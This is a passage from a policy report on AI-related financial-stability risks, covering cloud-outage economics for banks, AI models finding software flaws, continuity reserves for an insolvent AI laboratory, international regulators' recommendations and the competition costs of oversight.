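| 5% | $14.4 million | –$5.6 million |
| 10% | $28.8 million | +$8.8 million |
| 20% | $57.6 million | +$37.6 million |

The bank breaks even if the annual chance of a long outage is about 7%, or one every 14 years. Judging by past outages, the chance is well below that for most cloud regions. War and AI-assisted attacks may have raised the chance, but nobody can say by how much.

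The bank's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. Suppose an outage costs customers and other banks as much in total as it costs the bank, and a second supplier would reduce both losses by the same amount. The break-even chance of an outage then falls from about 7% to about 3.5%. If the true chance is between those figures, a second supplier is worthwhile for the public but not for the bank, and the bank will pay for one only if a rule requires it to.

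Whether a second supplier is worth its cost depends as much on testing as on the outage rate. A bank that has never practised switching suppliers might have only a 40% chance of managing it, which doubles the break-even chance of an outage to 14%. If the bank already pays for a second supplier and the outage rate is 5%, a yearly drill that raises q, the chance of a successful switch, from 40% to 80% avoids another $7.2 million of expected losses, well above the drill's $1 million cost. Form3, one of the newly designated British suppliers, goes further and runs its payment service on several clouds at once, so it doesn't have to start up an unused system in an emergency.

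Most banks have cheaper options to try first, such as keeping a copy of their data in another country where the law allows it.

### Sharing models with defenders and testing more often

Anthropic called its early-access programme for defenders Project Glasswing. According to Campagne, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, but that number doesn't show how many the owners have repaired.

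A better measure is the time from a repair becoming available to attackers exploiting the flaw. Campagne cites estimates from Google's security researchers that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to about minus seven in 2026, which means attackers typically exploited flaws about a week before a repair was available. If shared access is working, the average should rise again.

A central bank or trade body could hold the access on behalf of small banks and utilities with few specialists, and search the programs they share. Each extra organisation with access gives criminals another target to rob or deceive, so a few shared teams may be safer than thousands of separate accounts.

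Supervisors' tests also need to keep up with AI models' hacking ability. DORA requires important firms to hire testers who imitate real attackers, but normally only every three years. If the UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 trend continued, the length of hacking task that models can complete would double more than seven times between two such tests. The EU authorities plan to include AI risks in their 2027 oversight of critical suppliers, and the ECB has already made the largest banks look at the problem by demanding cyber plans.

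### Keeping an AI firm's services running through insolvency

A continuity plan for an AI laboratory needs money, a usable copy of the model and people to run it. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier would still lose $500 million a month after a price war, even with its research and debt payments suspended. To keep its service running for six months, long enough for most customers to move, it would need a $3 billion reserve in a trust that creditors couldn't touch. If the reserve earned 4% in government bonds and the laboratory's investors wanted 10%, holding it would cost about $180 million a year, or 0.3% of the laboratory's $60 billion in yearly sales before the price war.

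The laboratory could also deposit its model files with another company that had agreed to run them. This creates one more copy for a spy to steal, so it may not be worth the risk for a model whose customers could easily switch to another. The only convincing test is a drill in which the other company uses the stored copy to answer real requests.

British rules already require designated suppliers to plan for an orderly end to their critical services, whatever the cause. If the Treasury designated an AI laboratory, regulators could ask to see its plan, though the rules do not require a cash reserve. Large banks and governments could write the same terms into their contracts without waiting for a designation.

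Energy supply offers a precedent for going further. When the British supplier Bulb failed in November 2021 with about 1.5 million customers, it entered a special form of administration designed to keep energy flowing. The government lent the money to keep Bulb running until a rival, Octopus, took over the customers about a year later. A similar law for AI services would have to specify who provides the cash, but it would spare officials from improvising a rescue at short notice.

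### What the FSB, BIS and IMF have recommended

International bodies have mostly told banks how to use AI well, and have not addressed AI firms' own finances. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 practices, four on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing an AI system throughout its life. By mid-November, the FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* page listed them as final. But *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, so no firm has to adopt them. Mondaq (2026) adds that the FSB had not designed the draft to address the latest risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help.

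A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers on 28 August about private credit, AI valuations and growing leverage in stock markets.

Economists at the BIS described the industry's shift from cash to debt in January 2026. In December 2025, the committee of bank supervisors that the BIS hosts published principles for managing outside suppliers. Each country has to write these principles into its own rules. The IMF's Adrian asked supervisors to settle who is responsible when AI helps make a decision, to watch for faster trading in markets without circuit breakers, and to insist on understanding AI systems well enough to judge their controls.

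Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the ESRB's scientific committee, also propose changes to capital and liquidity rules, stronger circuit breakers, labels on financial products that use AI, and requirements for AI providers to bear some of the losses they cause. They say all of these need further analysis. So far, the binding measures that apply directly to suppliers are mainly the EU and British regimes, both of which were originally designed with cloud companies in mind.

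### What the safeguards cost competition and investment

Oversight can entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a supplier with sales of $100 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. The British government expects to designate only a few companies as critical third parties, so most small suppliers would avoid this cost. But banks might treat designation as an endorsement, which may be one reason AI companies are interested in it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation.

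The fees are still undecided, and the British regulators want opinions by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Competition law could offset some of the advantage of size by making it easier to switch suppliers. In October, the EU had a draft plan to apply its Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026).

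Adrian also argues that policymakers should not try to slow innovation. Most of these safeguards wouldn't slow it much. The extra capital would raise the interest rate on a loan by 0.4 percentage points, which adds $28 million a year on a $7 billion data-centre loan. That would stop only projects that were barely profitable, and those are the most likely to default. The objection is stronger against a hard cap on lending, which could block a good project as easily as a bad one. A supervisor who can't tell whether the boom is sound could start with disclosure and drills, which don't block any projects, and require more capital if banks' exposure keeps growing.
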